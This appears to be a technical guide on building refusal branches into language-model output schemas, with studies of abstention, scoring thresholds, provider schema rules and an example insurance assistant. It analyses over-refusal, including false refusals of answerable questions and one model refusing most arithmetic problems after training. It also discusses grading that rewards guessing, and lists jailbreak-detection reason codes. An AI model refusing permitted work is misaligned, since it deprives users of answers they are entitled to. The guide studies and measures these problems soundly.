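A customer can say which of two homes they mean in a few seconds, so "customer_input_needed" probably has a low *r* as well. The *r* for "staff_decision_needed" is higher, particularly at night when nobody is in the office. The rule doesn't apply to "not_permitted", because the company has ruled out answering however likely the answer is to be correct.

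### Risk-coverage curves

The rule handles one question at a time. To see how a threshold would affect a whole application, a developer can rank test questions by the model's confidence and calculate what share of its answers would be wrong if it answered only the top fifth, the top two-fifths, and so on. That share is the risk, and plotting it against coverage, the share of questions answered, gives a risk-coverage curve. The idea comes from research on selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) builds on it in a proposal for scoring language models.

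Here is an invented curve for 1,000 questions. The last two columns give the total score if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Risk | Score if refusing is free | Score if refusing costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 190 | −210 |
| 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 360 | 60 |
| 600 | 28 | 4.7% | **460** | 260 |
| 800 | 78 | 9.8% | 410 | **310** |
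| 1,000 | 198 | 19.8% | 10 | 10 |

Going from 600 to 800 answers adds 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so the model has a 75% chance of being right on these extra questions. The best cutoff is 600 answers if refusals carry no penalty, because the threshold for answering is then 80%, and 800 if each refusal loses half a point, which lowers the threshold to 70%.

A more cautious prompt may only move a model along the same curve of error rate against coverage (the share of questions it answers), giving fewer errors but also fewer answers. A model that better detects its own wrong answers has a lower curve, so it makes fewer errors at the same coverage. When two models differ in both error rate and coverage, one result from each is often not enough to determine which has the better curve.

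A system can easily avoid fabricating answers if it doesn't matter how many questions it answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The related preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the extreme example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program would never hallucinate, but it couldn't answer most questions.

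A form whose status is either "answered" or "not_answered" gives only one point on the curve. To draw the rest, the developer needs a confidence score for each question. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the probability of "not_answered" could serve as this score, but the developer would need to test how well it ranks the questions, as with any confidence score.

### The share of unanswerable questions

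The same refusal option can help one application and hurt another. Suppose it cuts the missed-refusal rate from 80% to 20% but also makes the model refuse 5% of answerable questions, and that the model would have answered those refused questions correctly. The table shows the effect on 1,000 questions, using the same values of 1 point for a right answer and 4 for a wrong one.

| | 100 unanswerable | 20 unanswerable |
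|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answers without the option | 80 | 16 |
| Fabricated answers with it | 20 | 4 |
| Fabricated answers prevented | 60 | 12 |
| Correct answers lost | 45 | 49 |
| Change in score if refusing is free | +195 | −1 |
| Change in score if refusing costs 0.5 | +142.5 | −31.5 |

Each prevented fabrication raises the score by *c* − *r* points, and each lost answer lowers it by *b* + *r*. If refusing carries no penalty, the gains offset the losses once about 2% of the questions are unanswerable. If each refusal loses half a point, this share rises to about 3.4%.

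Benchmarks often make half their questions unanswerable, as Lee's test of tool choice did. On 1,000 questions split this way, this option would prevent 300 fabrications and lose 25 answers, or one answer for every 12 fabrications prevented. In an application where 2% of questions are unanswerable, it would lose four answers for every fabrication prevented.

The calculation changes if some of the refused answers would have been wrong. If that were true of 10 of the 49 lost answers in the right-hand column, and refusals carried no penalty, the option would gain 49 points instead of losing one. This is realistic, since most of Gemma 4 E4B's extra refusals in TRAPSBench seem to have replaced wrong answers. A developer should therefore count the correct answers lost, which may be far fewer than the false refusals.

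### An instruction, an external gate and both

A developer can ask the model to refuse, or have another program block doubtful answers. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) compared the two approaches using 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. Ten questions could be answered from the supplied text. The other 40 had no answer in the text, came with two conflicting sources, came with related but unhelpful text, or included pressure to answer confidently.

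The instruction told the model to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The gate worked from outside the model and combined three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- **Agreement:** how many of three generated responses gave the same answer.
- **Stability:** how similar the response was when the question was reworded.
- **Coverage of the source:** what share of the response's content words appeared in the supplied text.

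It blocked the answer if the average of the three was below 0.45. The table gives the percentage of all 50 questions on which each model gave an answer it should not have.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38 | 30 | 50 |
| Instruction | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gate | 20 | 18 | 24 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each refused one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen reports this as 10% over-cautious abstention, but one refusal in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. The gate alone blocked none of the ten.

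The overall results offer at best weak support for Hintsanen's conclusion that neither method is enough alone. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for the two GPT-4o models and improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's result by one question in 50.

The gate failed most often when two sources disagreed, letting through seven of ten answers from each GPT-4o model. It measures only whether responses are consistent and use words from the supplied text, and a model that always follows the same source meets both criteria. If two policy pages gave different flood limits, the gate would probably pass an answer with either limit.

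In another test, the models got 100 questions without any supporting text, and Hintsanen counted every answer as a failure. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 62 of them, while the gate blocked all 100. But the gate's third measure is automatically zero when there is no text, so an answer could pass only if the other two were very high. The test also couldn't measure how many correct answers from memory the gate would have blocked, which is the loss that matters for an application that allows such answers.

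The gate has a running cost too, since it needs at least four responses for each question.

### Models that refuse without an invitation

Some models refuse often even when the prompt doesn't offer that option. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to write roughly 200 words on each of a set of subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database, and to include three particular facts about each. The models got no documents and no instruction about refusing. A program classified each response as a refusal, a mismatch with an encyclopedia's description of the subject, or a match.

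Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave answers that matched the description for 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and gave mismatched answers to 30.0%, while Gemma declined 2.5% and gave mismatched answers to 58.7%. Llama's extra refusals seem to have replaced errors without reducing matching answers, though the two models may not have known the same subjects.

For other models, the comparison depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The table gives approximate percentages of all questions, derived from Robertson and colleagues' rates. The scores give 1 point for a matching answer and 0 for a refusal.

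| Model | Declined | Mismatched | Matched | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 11 | 89 | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 7 | 83 | 75 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 22 | 78 | 57 | −8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50 | 4 | 46 | 43 | 31 |

Both GPT-4.1 models score higher than their GPT-5 counterparts when the penalty for an error is 1 point, but lower when it is 4 points. GPT-5 mini's frequent refusals therefore look excessive under the smaller penalty but sensible under the larger one.

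These scores overstate how well all four models did, because a response can match the description and still contain false facts. About 40% of the checked responses from larger models contained one false fact, and another 19% contained two or three. The sorting also agreed with human judgment only 79% of the time. And the benchmark doesn't show whether a model could have answered the questions it declined, so it can't separate false refusals from correct ones.

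Robertson and colleagues suggest that a refusal should tell users where they can find reliable information. This lowers *r* in the break-even rule by making each unnecessary refusal less of a loss, although it doesn't make the model better at choosing when to refuse.

### What reasoning training does to refusals

Developers often train models to reason at length before answering, which can make them less likely to refuse. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on questions they should have declined to answer. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the fields their training focused on.

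Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models' reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out, and sometimes the models made up information missing from the question. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions.

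To find out which part of training was responsible, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Training on example replies and on preferences mostly improved abstention, while the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced it. Training on example replies did, however, sharply reduce abstention on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. These questions are the most like the flood question, and the researchers suspect that the training data contained too few of them.

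Two pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025 are a narrow basis for a general claim, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when its reasoning effort varied. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, that the effect depends on the prompt. They trained a 14B Qwen3 base model on mathematics, first with example solutions and then with rewards for correct answers. They ran AbstentionBench with and without an instruction to abstain when appropriate. The table gives the results as percentages.

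| | Mathematics problems solved | Unanswerable questions refused, no instruction | Unanswerable questions refused, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 38.7 | 59.5 |
| After training | 67.2 | 45.2 | 49.9 |

Training made the model refuse more of the unanswerable questions when it wasn't given the instruction and fewer when it was. The instruction raised correct refusals by 21 points before training but by only 5 afterwards. For a developer who relies on a refusal option, this loss of responsiveness to the instruction may matter more than the change in the model's default behavior.

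With the instruction, the training also reduced unnecessary refusals from about 4.7% to 1.9% of all questions. So part of the change was a move along the risk-coverage curve, towards more answers, both correct and incorrect.

Li and colleagues (not the team that sorted refusals by their justification) argue that the loss is avoidable. Before the mathematics training, they taught the model to judge which of two solutions had more trustworthy reasoning. Compared with standard training, this raised the 14B model's final mathematics score by 2.2 points and a combined measure of correct and unnecessary abstention by 5.6 points.

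### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. The break-even threshold is therefore 0%, and a model maximizes its expected score by never refusing. Ravikumar notes that on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam with four options per question, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and a refusal earns nothing.

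Kalai and colleagues found that the great majority of popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so this grading makes guessing more common. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5 mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

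A developer can make the same mistake when comparing prompts. Tenckhoff and colleagues' scoring rule for email extraction, with *c* = 1 and *r* = 2, has a break-even threshold below zero. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0% and 100%, depending on how much better each outcome is than the next.

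As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the question state how answers will be scored. They would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 80%, the penalty is 0.8/0.2, or 4 points, as in the insurance example.

The test used 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It included a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. At zero, however, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers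 instead of abstaining, so it was a different method.

All four models refused more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by refusing every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error is easy and seems to help, but it does not ensure that the model will apply the threshold correctly.

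### Training that rewards refusals

Early attempts to train models to refuse relied mainly on examples. R-Tuning, published in 2024, taught models to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond their knowledge. Learn to Refuse, from the same year, limited a model to a separate knowledge base and had it refuse questions the knowledge base didn't cover.

The more recent *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards instead, giving a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several replies to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals score above average, so the model learns to refuse that sort of question. If another reply in the group is correct, it scores higher than the refusals, and the model learns to try.

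When refusals and wrong answers both receive a reward of −1, training on a group without a correct answer does not favor refusing. In the break-even rule, *r* then equals *c*, so the threshold is zero. Wei and colleagues in effect tested several thresholds by changing the reward for a refusal. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, using retrieved documents to answer factual questions from CRAG. The threshold column comes from the break-even rule, and the other columns are percentages of all questions.

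| Reward for refusing | Break-even threshold | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model trained with a neutral reward for refusing gave more correct answers than the untrained model and fewer than half as many wrong ones. The training also improved its use of documents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusing. The fairer comparison is with the model that lost a point for refusing. Relative to that model, the neutral reward lowered correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. The average reductions over four sets of questions were larger, at 7.8 points for correct answers and 28.9 points for wrong ones.

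Raising the refusal reward from neutral to +0.5 was a worse trade-off, removing 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 of correct ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward gives the best balance. But their main measure, like the neutral reward, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and gives nothing for refusals. If the measure gave half a point for a refusal, the model trained with +0.5 would outscore the neutral one, 51.6 to 49.2. And if it deducted 4 points for a wrong answer, all five models would score below zero, so none would be ready for the insurance company.

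Training with rewards also generalized better to new kinds of question than training on examples. Wei and colleagues built their own version of R-Tuning by asking the model each training question 256 times and making "I don't know" the correct answer if every attempt failed. They trained the R-Tuning and TruthRL models on CRAG, then gave both school arithmetic problems. The R-Tuning model refused 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. The TruthRL model refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. The R-Tuning model may have learned to refuse anything unfamiliar instead of questions it couldn't answer.

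### From free text to a form

None of these studies used a schema with a refusal value. Hintsanen's came closest, because a program recognized refusals by a fixed keyword, "ABSTAIN", at the start of the reply. In AbstentionBench, KGHaluBench, TruthRL and the study by Li and colleagues, models replied in free text, and a judge model or a matching program identified which replies were refusals.

The break-even rule and the base-rate calculation apply to any format, but the measured rates may not. AbstentionBench counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question. With a form that allows only "yes", "no" and "cannot_determine", the model has to turn such a reply into one of the three. If it picks "yes", the abstention becomes a missed refusal, and if it picks "cannot_determine", the user loses a partial answer that might have helped.

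The tests with PhantomFill and with a bare "Unknown" option showed that the format can also change how often a model refuses. So a low rate of false refusals in free text is weak evidence of a low rate on a form.

The effects of training are more likely to carry over, at least in direction, because training changes the model itself. A model trained to answer "I don't know" when its documents fall short should also assign a higher probability to "not_answered". But none of these studies tested this, and a higher probability may not be enough, because under constrained decoding the refusal value has to be more probable than every other permitted answer.

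A developer can measure how much helpfulness is lost by running the same questions through the form with and without the refusal value. The test needs far more than Hintsanen's ten answerable questions. With 300 answerable questions, a false-refusal rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The developer also needs to use real usage data to estimate what share of questions are unanswerable, since a test set built to contain plenty of them will understate the loss.

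## How is a refusal option built into a working application?

A developer adds a refusal branch to the schema, writes code to handle each reason code, and checks answers against the source before the application uses them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all enforce a schema with a refusal branch, but the developer has to write it. The surrounding code matters as much as the schema because a model can still return the wrong branch even when the schema is well designed.

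### What the providers supply

*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced schema enforcement together with a "refusal" field that signals safety refusals. In *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked for the same signal when an image contains nothing to extract. OpenAI's current guide still limits the field to safety refusals. The announcement's example schema for meeting notes uses null for missing facts, allowing it for a task's due date or owner if the notes don't specify one.

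Anthropic's safety signal is more detailed. In a sample response from Anthropic, the stop reason "refusal" comes with a category, "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. This is a typed refusal, but it covers only refusals made for safety reasons.

The next table compares the schema rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's rules come from the Gemini guide *Structured outputs* and Google Cloud's *Structured output*. The JSON Schema keyword "anyOf" specifies a choice between alternatives.

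| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | None; the schema must require every field | Up to 24 per request | Allowed |
| Null | Allowed | Allowed, within the limit below | Allowed |
| Branches (anyOf) | Allowed, but not at the top level | Allowed, within the limit below | Allowed |
| Limit on fields with several types or branches | None given | 16 per request | None given |
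| Order of fields in the output | Same as the schema | Required fields first, then optional ones | Same as the schema |

A schema that has to work with all three providers should therefore put the choice of branches inside an outer object. In an example from Google's guide, a "decision" field holds details of either spam or acceptable content.

Long extraction forms can exceed Anthropic's limit of 16 nullable fields. For an invoice form with 20 such fields, the developer could split the form into two requests, or replace null with "not_stated" in fields that have a fixed list of values, since an extra enum value doesn't count towards the limit.

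The rules for field order can change. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Castillo tested 100 randomly generated schemas, and Gemini returned the fields in alphabetical order every time. Under that rule, "answer" would come before "evidence" whatever the developer intended. Google now documents that Gemini follows schema order, but a developer who relies on field order should still check some real outputs.

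### Google's list of reasons

Google's Vertex AI Search, a service that answers questions from a company's documents, already returns reason codes when it skips an answer. The codes come from Google Cloud's reference documentation, which defines eleven reasons plus a default for "unspecified":

| Kind of problem | Code | When the service skips the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | OUT_OF_DOMAIN_QUERY_IGNORED | No search result is highly relevant |
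| Evidence | NO_RELEVANT_CONTENT | The search results contain nothing relevant |
| Evidence | LOW_GROUNDED_ANSWER | It couldn't generate a well-grounded answer |
| Intent | NON_ANSWER_SEEKING_QUERY_IGNORED | The query is small talk |
| Intent | NON_ANSWER_SEEKING_QUERY_IGNORED_V2 | The query has no clear intent |
| Safety or policy | ADVERSARIAL_QUERY_IGNORED | The query is adversarial |
| Safety or policy | JAIL_BREAKING_QUERY_IGNORED | The query tries to change how the service behaves |
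| Safety or policy | POTENTIAL_POLICY_VIOLATION | The content may be violent or toxic, for example |
| Safety or policy | CUSTOMER_POLICY_VIOLATION | The content violates the company's own policy |
| Developer's choice | USER_DEFINED_CLASSIFICATION_QUERY_IGNORED | The query falls into a class the developer defined |
| Mixed | UNHELPFUL_ANSWER | The answer is unhelpful for any of several reasons |

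A program can use most of these codes to choose its next step. It can search again after "NO_RELEVANT_CONTENT" and politely refuse after "CUSTOMER_POLICY_VIOLATION". "UNHELPFUL_ANSWER" is less useful because it covers unanswerable questions, irrelevant answers and bad formatting. A retry might fix the formatting but would not help with an unanswerable question. The insurance assistant also needs a code for conflicting sources, which the list lacks.

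According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the API returns the reasons in a list next to the answer text, so one skipped answer can have several. The insurance assistant instead returns a single code, chosen by order of priority. A list keeps more information, but the application needs its own rule for choosing between "search again" and "decline".

Some reason codes depend on settings. The filter for adversarial queries is off by default, according to Google Cloud. There is a similar setting for relevance, according to a copy of Google's interface description in the Chromium code repository. If a developer sets it to false, the service generates answers from all search results, however irrelevant. If a code never appears in the logs, the problem may never have occurred, or the check may not have been turned on.

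A reason code can also come from outside the model that writes the answer. In Google's service, a classifier checks the query for adversarial intent, and the service skips the answer if the classifier finds any. Similarly, the insurance company's own check on who may see a policy could set "not_permitted" without calling the model.

Google Cloud recommends a newer method, StreamAssist, over the search and answer methods for its Gemini Enterprise product, so developers starting now may want to check whether this service is still the right one.

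### An invoice made from nothing

The forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data* describes a real form without a refusal branch. A team was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a schema generated from the prompt "Invoice data". The team instructed the model to leave all fields at their default values if it couldn't extract meaningful data. When the team sent empty or meaningless input, the model filled in the form anyway, and its made-up entries included the invalid email address mentioned earlier.

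The instruction was unclear because "default values" has no definite meaning unless the schema or prompt defines them. One forum member pointed out that the output contained the year 1970, a common default for dates, so the model may have been trying to follow the instruction. If so, the output was a refusal that no program could recognize.

This member proposed the "insufficient_info" branch, which would sit beside the invoice branch in an outer object so that a program could detect the refusal by its shape. They also suggested specifying in the prompt what the model should write when there is no email address.

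The second suggestion is riskier for a field with a required format. When the member told the model to write the text "null" as the email address, it did, but then kept generating until it reached the length limit. The member wondered whether the decoder still required an "@" sign. Elsewhere in the thread, the member argued that OpenAI's service ignores the email format, although OpenAI's guide lists it as supported. The text "null" violates the format if the service enforces it, and the format provides no protection otherwise. Allowing a real null as a separate type avoids the conflict.

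Checking for empty input in code before calling the model would have been simpler still. The team could reproduce the problem only in the playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out prompts, and not through the API. The thread therefore doesn't show how often the problem would have occurred in the finished application.

### The insurance assistant's schema

This schema gives the insurance assistant the two branches described in the forum thread and the five reason codes chosen earlier:

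```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "result": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "description": "Use only if the pages settle the question.",
          "properties": {
            "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["answered"] },
            "page": { "type": "integer" },
            "quotation": {
              "type": "string",
              "description": "The exact words on that page that settle it."
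            },
            "covered": { "type": "string", "enum": ["yes", "no"] }
          },
          "required": ["status", "page", "quotation", "covered"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "description": "Use in every other case.",
          "properties": {
            "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["not_answered"] },
            "reason_code": {
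              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["not_permitted", "customer_input_needed",
                       "staff_decision_needed", "missing_information",
                       "other"]
            },
            "missing": {
              "type": "string",
              "description": "What is missing or wrong, in one sentence."
            },
            "next_step": {
              "type": ["string", "null"],
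              "description": "Words to search for, or a question to ask."
            }
          },
          "required": ["status", "reason_code", "missing", "next_step"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each "status" field permits only one value, which labels its branch. OpenAI and Anthropic both require "additionalProperties": false, which stops the model from adding fields the schema doesn't define.

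The application still uses the reason code to choose what happens next. The "next_step" field only supplies the text needed for that step, such as search terms or a question for the customer. The field can be null because a forbidden request has no next step.

An answer to the flood question might depend on two passages, one that covers "the dwelling" and one that defines that term. If this happens often, the developer should replace the "page" and "quotation" fields with a list of passages.

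The prompt still has to define each code and state when to refuse, because several models in earlier tests did not use a refusal option when the prompt gave no rule for it. For this assistant, the rule could be: "Answer only if the exact words of the pages settle the question. Otherwise, return the first reason code that applies."

Developers should keep personal details out of the schema. Anthropic caches schemas separately from messages for up to 24 hours, and it warns that health information in a schema doesn't get the protection it would in a message. If the model has to pick between a customer's two insured addresses, for example, the developer should put them in the prompt rather than list them as enum values in the schema.

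### Why not one flat object?

A simpler design puts all the fields in one object and lets each of them be null:

```
{
  "page": null,
  "quotation": null,
  "covered": "yes",
  "reason_code": "missing_information",
  "missing": "The definition of 'dwelling'",
  "next_step": null
}
```

This object is valid under the flat schema, but it contains both an answer and a refusal. A program that reads only "covered" would tell the customer that the garage is covered, while one that checks "reason_code" first would search again.

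Such contradictions are possible because each of the six fields can be null or filled independently, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Only three make sense. An answer fills the first three fields and leaves the others null, while a refusal does the opposite, except that its next step may also be null. The branched schema permits only these three, so the decoder rules out the other 61.

A flat object can work if the application checks the field values together and rejects invalid combinations. It is also the better choice for extraction, where each field is a separate question. An invoice without a due date still has a total, which would be lost if the schema required the model to answer or refuse the whole invoice.

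The branched form doesn't prevent every contradiction, because the schema can require a quotation but can't ensure that it's relevant. A model can still choose "answered", quote the clause about "the dwelling" and report that the garage is covered.

### Should the status come before the evidence?

In the branched schema, the model writes "answered" or "not_answered" before it writes a quotation. Once the model has written "answered", the decoder blocks the refusal branch. If it then finds no suitable passage, the model has to quote an unsuitable one or invent one.

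The developer can put the evidence first by moving "page" and "quotation" in front of "result" and letting both be null. The model then looks for a passage before it decides. But this form also permits an answer with a null quotation, which the application would have to reject.

The closest thing to a test of field order comes from a company that sells virtual agents. Vonage's *Eliminating Hallucinations in LLM-Driven Virtual Agents* (2026) describes an agent for a medical clinic that could book, reschedule and cancel appointments. It had invented other abilities, for example by offering to look up blood test results. Vonage added three fields in front of the answer: evidence from the prompt, a list of the requests the agent could handle, and whether this request was out of scope. It then compared the old and new forms on 97 requests that the agent should have declined:

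| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Requests matched to a task they didn't fit | 14 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 0 |
| Incorrect outputs in total | 23 | 1 |

Vonage reports that the agent recognized legitimate requests as well as before, but gives no figures for this.

The error rate fell from 23.7% to 1.0%, but the test doesn't show that field order caused the drop, because Vonage added fields and changed the order at the same time. In its published example, the field for the matched task still comes before the three new ones, so their contents couldn't have affected the match. Yet wrong matches fell from 14 to 1. The new field names may have acted as an instruction, since "out_of_scope_request" describes what the model should look for, or the deployed form may differ from the example. The requests were also deliberately out of scope, which probably makes them easier to recognize than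 questions that a policy page almost answers.

Barali and Paudel's result suggests the opposite when reasoning comes first, but their model had no refusal branch to use after it detected the shortage.

Field order may matter less for models that reason before they write any JSON. Anthropic applies the schema only to the final output, so a model can reason freely first and may have found its passage by the time it writes the status. I would keep the status first for such a model, because the branched form then rules out more contradictions. For a model that starts the JSON immediately, I would try putting the evidence first. The change takes a few minutes, and you can compare both versions on the same test questions.

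Whichever order the developer chooses, the evidence field should contain a quotation or a short explanation, not the model's full reasoning. According to Anthropic's guide, requesting step-by-step thinking in a field may trigger a safety refusal in the category "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic explains in its advice on rewording such requests that asking for the evidence behind a result is acceptable.

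### Following one refusal through the application

Suppose the model replies to the flood question like this:

```
{
  "result": {
    "status": "not_answered",
    "reason_code": "missing_information",
    "missing": "The definition of 'dwelling'",
    "next_step": "definition dwelling garage outbuilding"
  }
}
```

The application first checks that it has received a complete, ordinary response. If the model reached its length limit, the application can try again with a higher one. A safety refusal needs separate handling. Anthropic returns safety refusals with status code 200, the web's usual code for success, so a program that watches only for errors would miss the refusal and try to read it as JSON. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard any partial output. The application should also remove or reword the message that caused the refusal before continuing the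 conversation, or the service will keep refusing.

Next, the application validates the JSON against the schema. Even with constrained decoding, Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalization of enum values, so a case-sensitive comparison could reject a correct code. Capitalization typically changes in a letter after a space, so codes with underscores are safer than codes with spaces. A case-insensitive comparison avoids the problem.

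The reason code then determines the route:

| Code | What the application does | What the customer reads |
|---|---|---|
| not_permitted | Ends the request | "I can't help with that here." |
| customer_input_needed | Waits for a reply, then calls the model again | The question in "next_step" |
| staff_decision_needed | Opens a case for an employee | "A colleague will look at this and reply to you." |
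| missing_information | Searches the policy with the words in "next_step"; after two failed searches, opens a case | "I'm still checking your policy." |
| other | Opens a case and alerts the developer | "A colleague will look at this and reply to you." |

The application has to enforce the limit of two searches, since the model can't count them.

Most of the messages shown to customers are fixed sentences that the developer wrote. The model's explanation in "missing" goes to employees and the log but not to the customer, because it may be wrong or reveal something private. The customer does see the model's question in "next_step", which can also mislead them. For example, "When did you buy your flood extension?" would suggest to a customer without one that they have it. For common cases, the developer can write the question beforehand and use the model's text only to guide employees.

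If the case then continues as described earlier, with a search that finds the definition, the log might look like this:

| Call | Pages supplied | Result | What was missing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 13 | missing_information | The definition of "dwelling" | Searched again |
| 2 | 4, 12, 13 | customer_input_needed | Whether the garage is attached | Asked the customer |
| 3 | 4, 12, 13 and the customer's reply | answered: "no" | – | Checked the quotation and replied |

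Each entry should also record the versions of the model, prompt and schema, so that a developer can see which of them changed when the refusals changed. If the page numbers in the log show that the first search often misses page 4, the developer can fix the search so that customers don't have to wait for a second one.

Missed refusals don't appear in a log of refusals because they look like ordinary answers. To find them, someone at the company has to read a random sample of answered questions alongside their source pages. If 6 of 200 sampled answers lack support, about 3% of all answers probably do, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%.

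### Checks outside the model

Google's Gemini guide advises developers to validate values in the application and to prepare for outputs that fit the schema but are wrong. For the insurance assistant, the most useful check is whether the quotation appears on the page the model named. A program can search that page for the exact words after removing differences in spacing, line breaks and quotation marks introduced by the PDF. It should also require a minimum quotation length, since a phrase such as "the policy" appears on almost every page.

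The developer has to build this check because Anthropic's API returns an error when a request turns on both an enforced schema and the citation feature, which links answers to passages in the supplied documents.

The check catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show whether a real one, such as the clause about "the dwelling", supports the answer. A second model can judge this, though it will make mistakes too. A company might use it to review every "yes", because a wrong "yes" is more serious, and send doubtful cases to an employee.

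If the quotation isn't on the page, the application can treat the answer as a refusal. It could record its own code, "answer_not_supported", much like Google's "LOW_GROUNDED_ANSWER". This code shouldn't be in the model's schema, because the application sets it after the model replies. One retry may be worthwhile, since the model may have copied a passage inaccurately. The retry message should repeat that refusing is acceptable, because a bare error message might lead the model to return any quotation that passes the check.

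*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) combines several such checks in an assistant for tax documents. The system searches 298 public documents from American tax authorities and refuses, without generating an answer, if the best passage's similarity to the question is below a threshold. Otherwise, a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 3B, writes an answer from the passages, and a program checks that every paragraph has a citation in the right format. If any paragraph fails this check, the model tries again with stronger instructions, and after several failures the system refuses. When the system refuses, it displays a message that the evidence is insufficient and may point to the closest passages.

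On 55 test questions, reviewers found that the cited text fully supported the claims 94.5% of the time and that 1.8% of claims lacked evidence. The system correctly refused in 88.0% of cases where no information existed. The first two figures match 52 and 1 out of 55, so they may include questions the system refused. One failure in 55 is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. The results table covers only the complete system, so it doesn't show how much each check contributed.

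Shanivendra's similarity threshold takes little compute and works best for questions unrelated to the documents. For most answerable questions, the best passage had a similarity above 0.55. But the clause about flood damage to "the dwelling" is very similar to a question about flood damage to a garage, so that question would probably pass the threshold, and the model would still need a refusal branch.

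Programs can also check the format of individual values. Vonage's agent once accepted "ab1234" as a booking number, although the format is three letters and three digits. The new form has the model write the required pattern in a notation that programs can run, along with its own judgment of whether the number fits. The application then runs the pattern itself and rejects numbers that don't match. This still depends on the model writing the right pattern, so a developer who knows the format beforehand should write it instead.

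### Testing before release and after every change

OpenAI's guide recommends running tests to find the structure that works best, but it doesn't explain how to test refusals. A test for the insurance assistant could follow these steps:

1. **Collect real questions.** Take several hundred from customers, with the policy pages that answer them.
2. **Make matched pairs.** For each question, remove the page or detail that settles it and keep everything else. Someone should confirm that the remaining pages don't answer it another way.
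3. **Label the reasons.** Two people do this independently, as described earlier.
4. **Run the real system.** Use the same model version, prompt, schema and interface as the application.
5. **Count every outcome.** Report missed refusals, false refusals, wrong codes, wrong answers, broken outputs and safety refusals separately.

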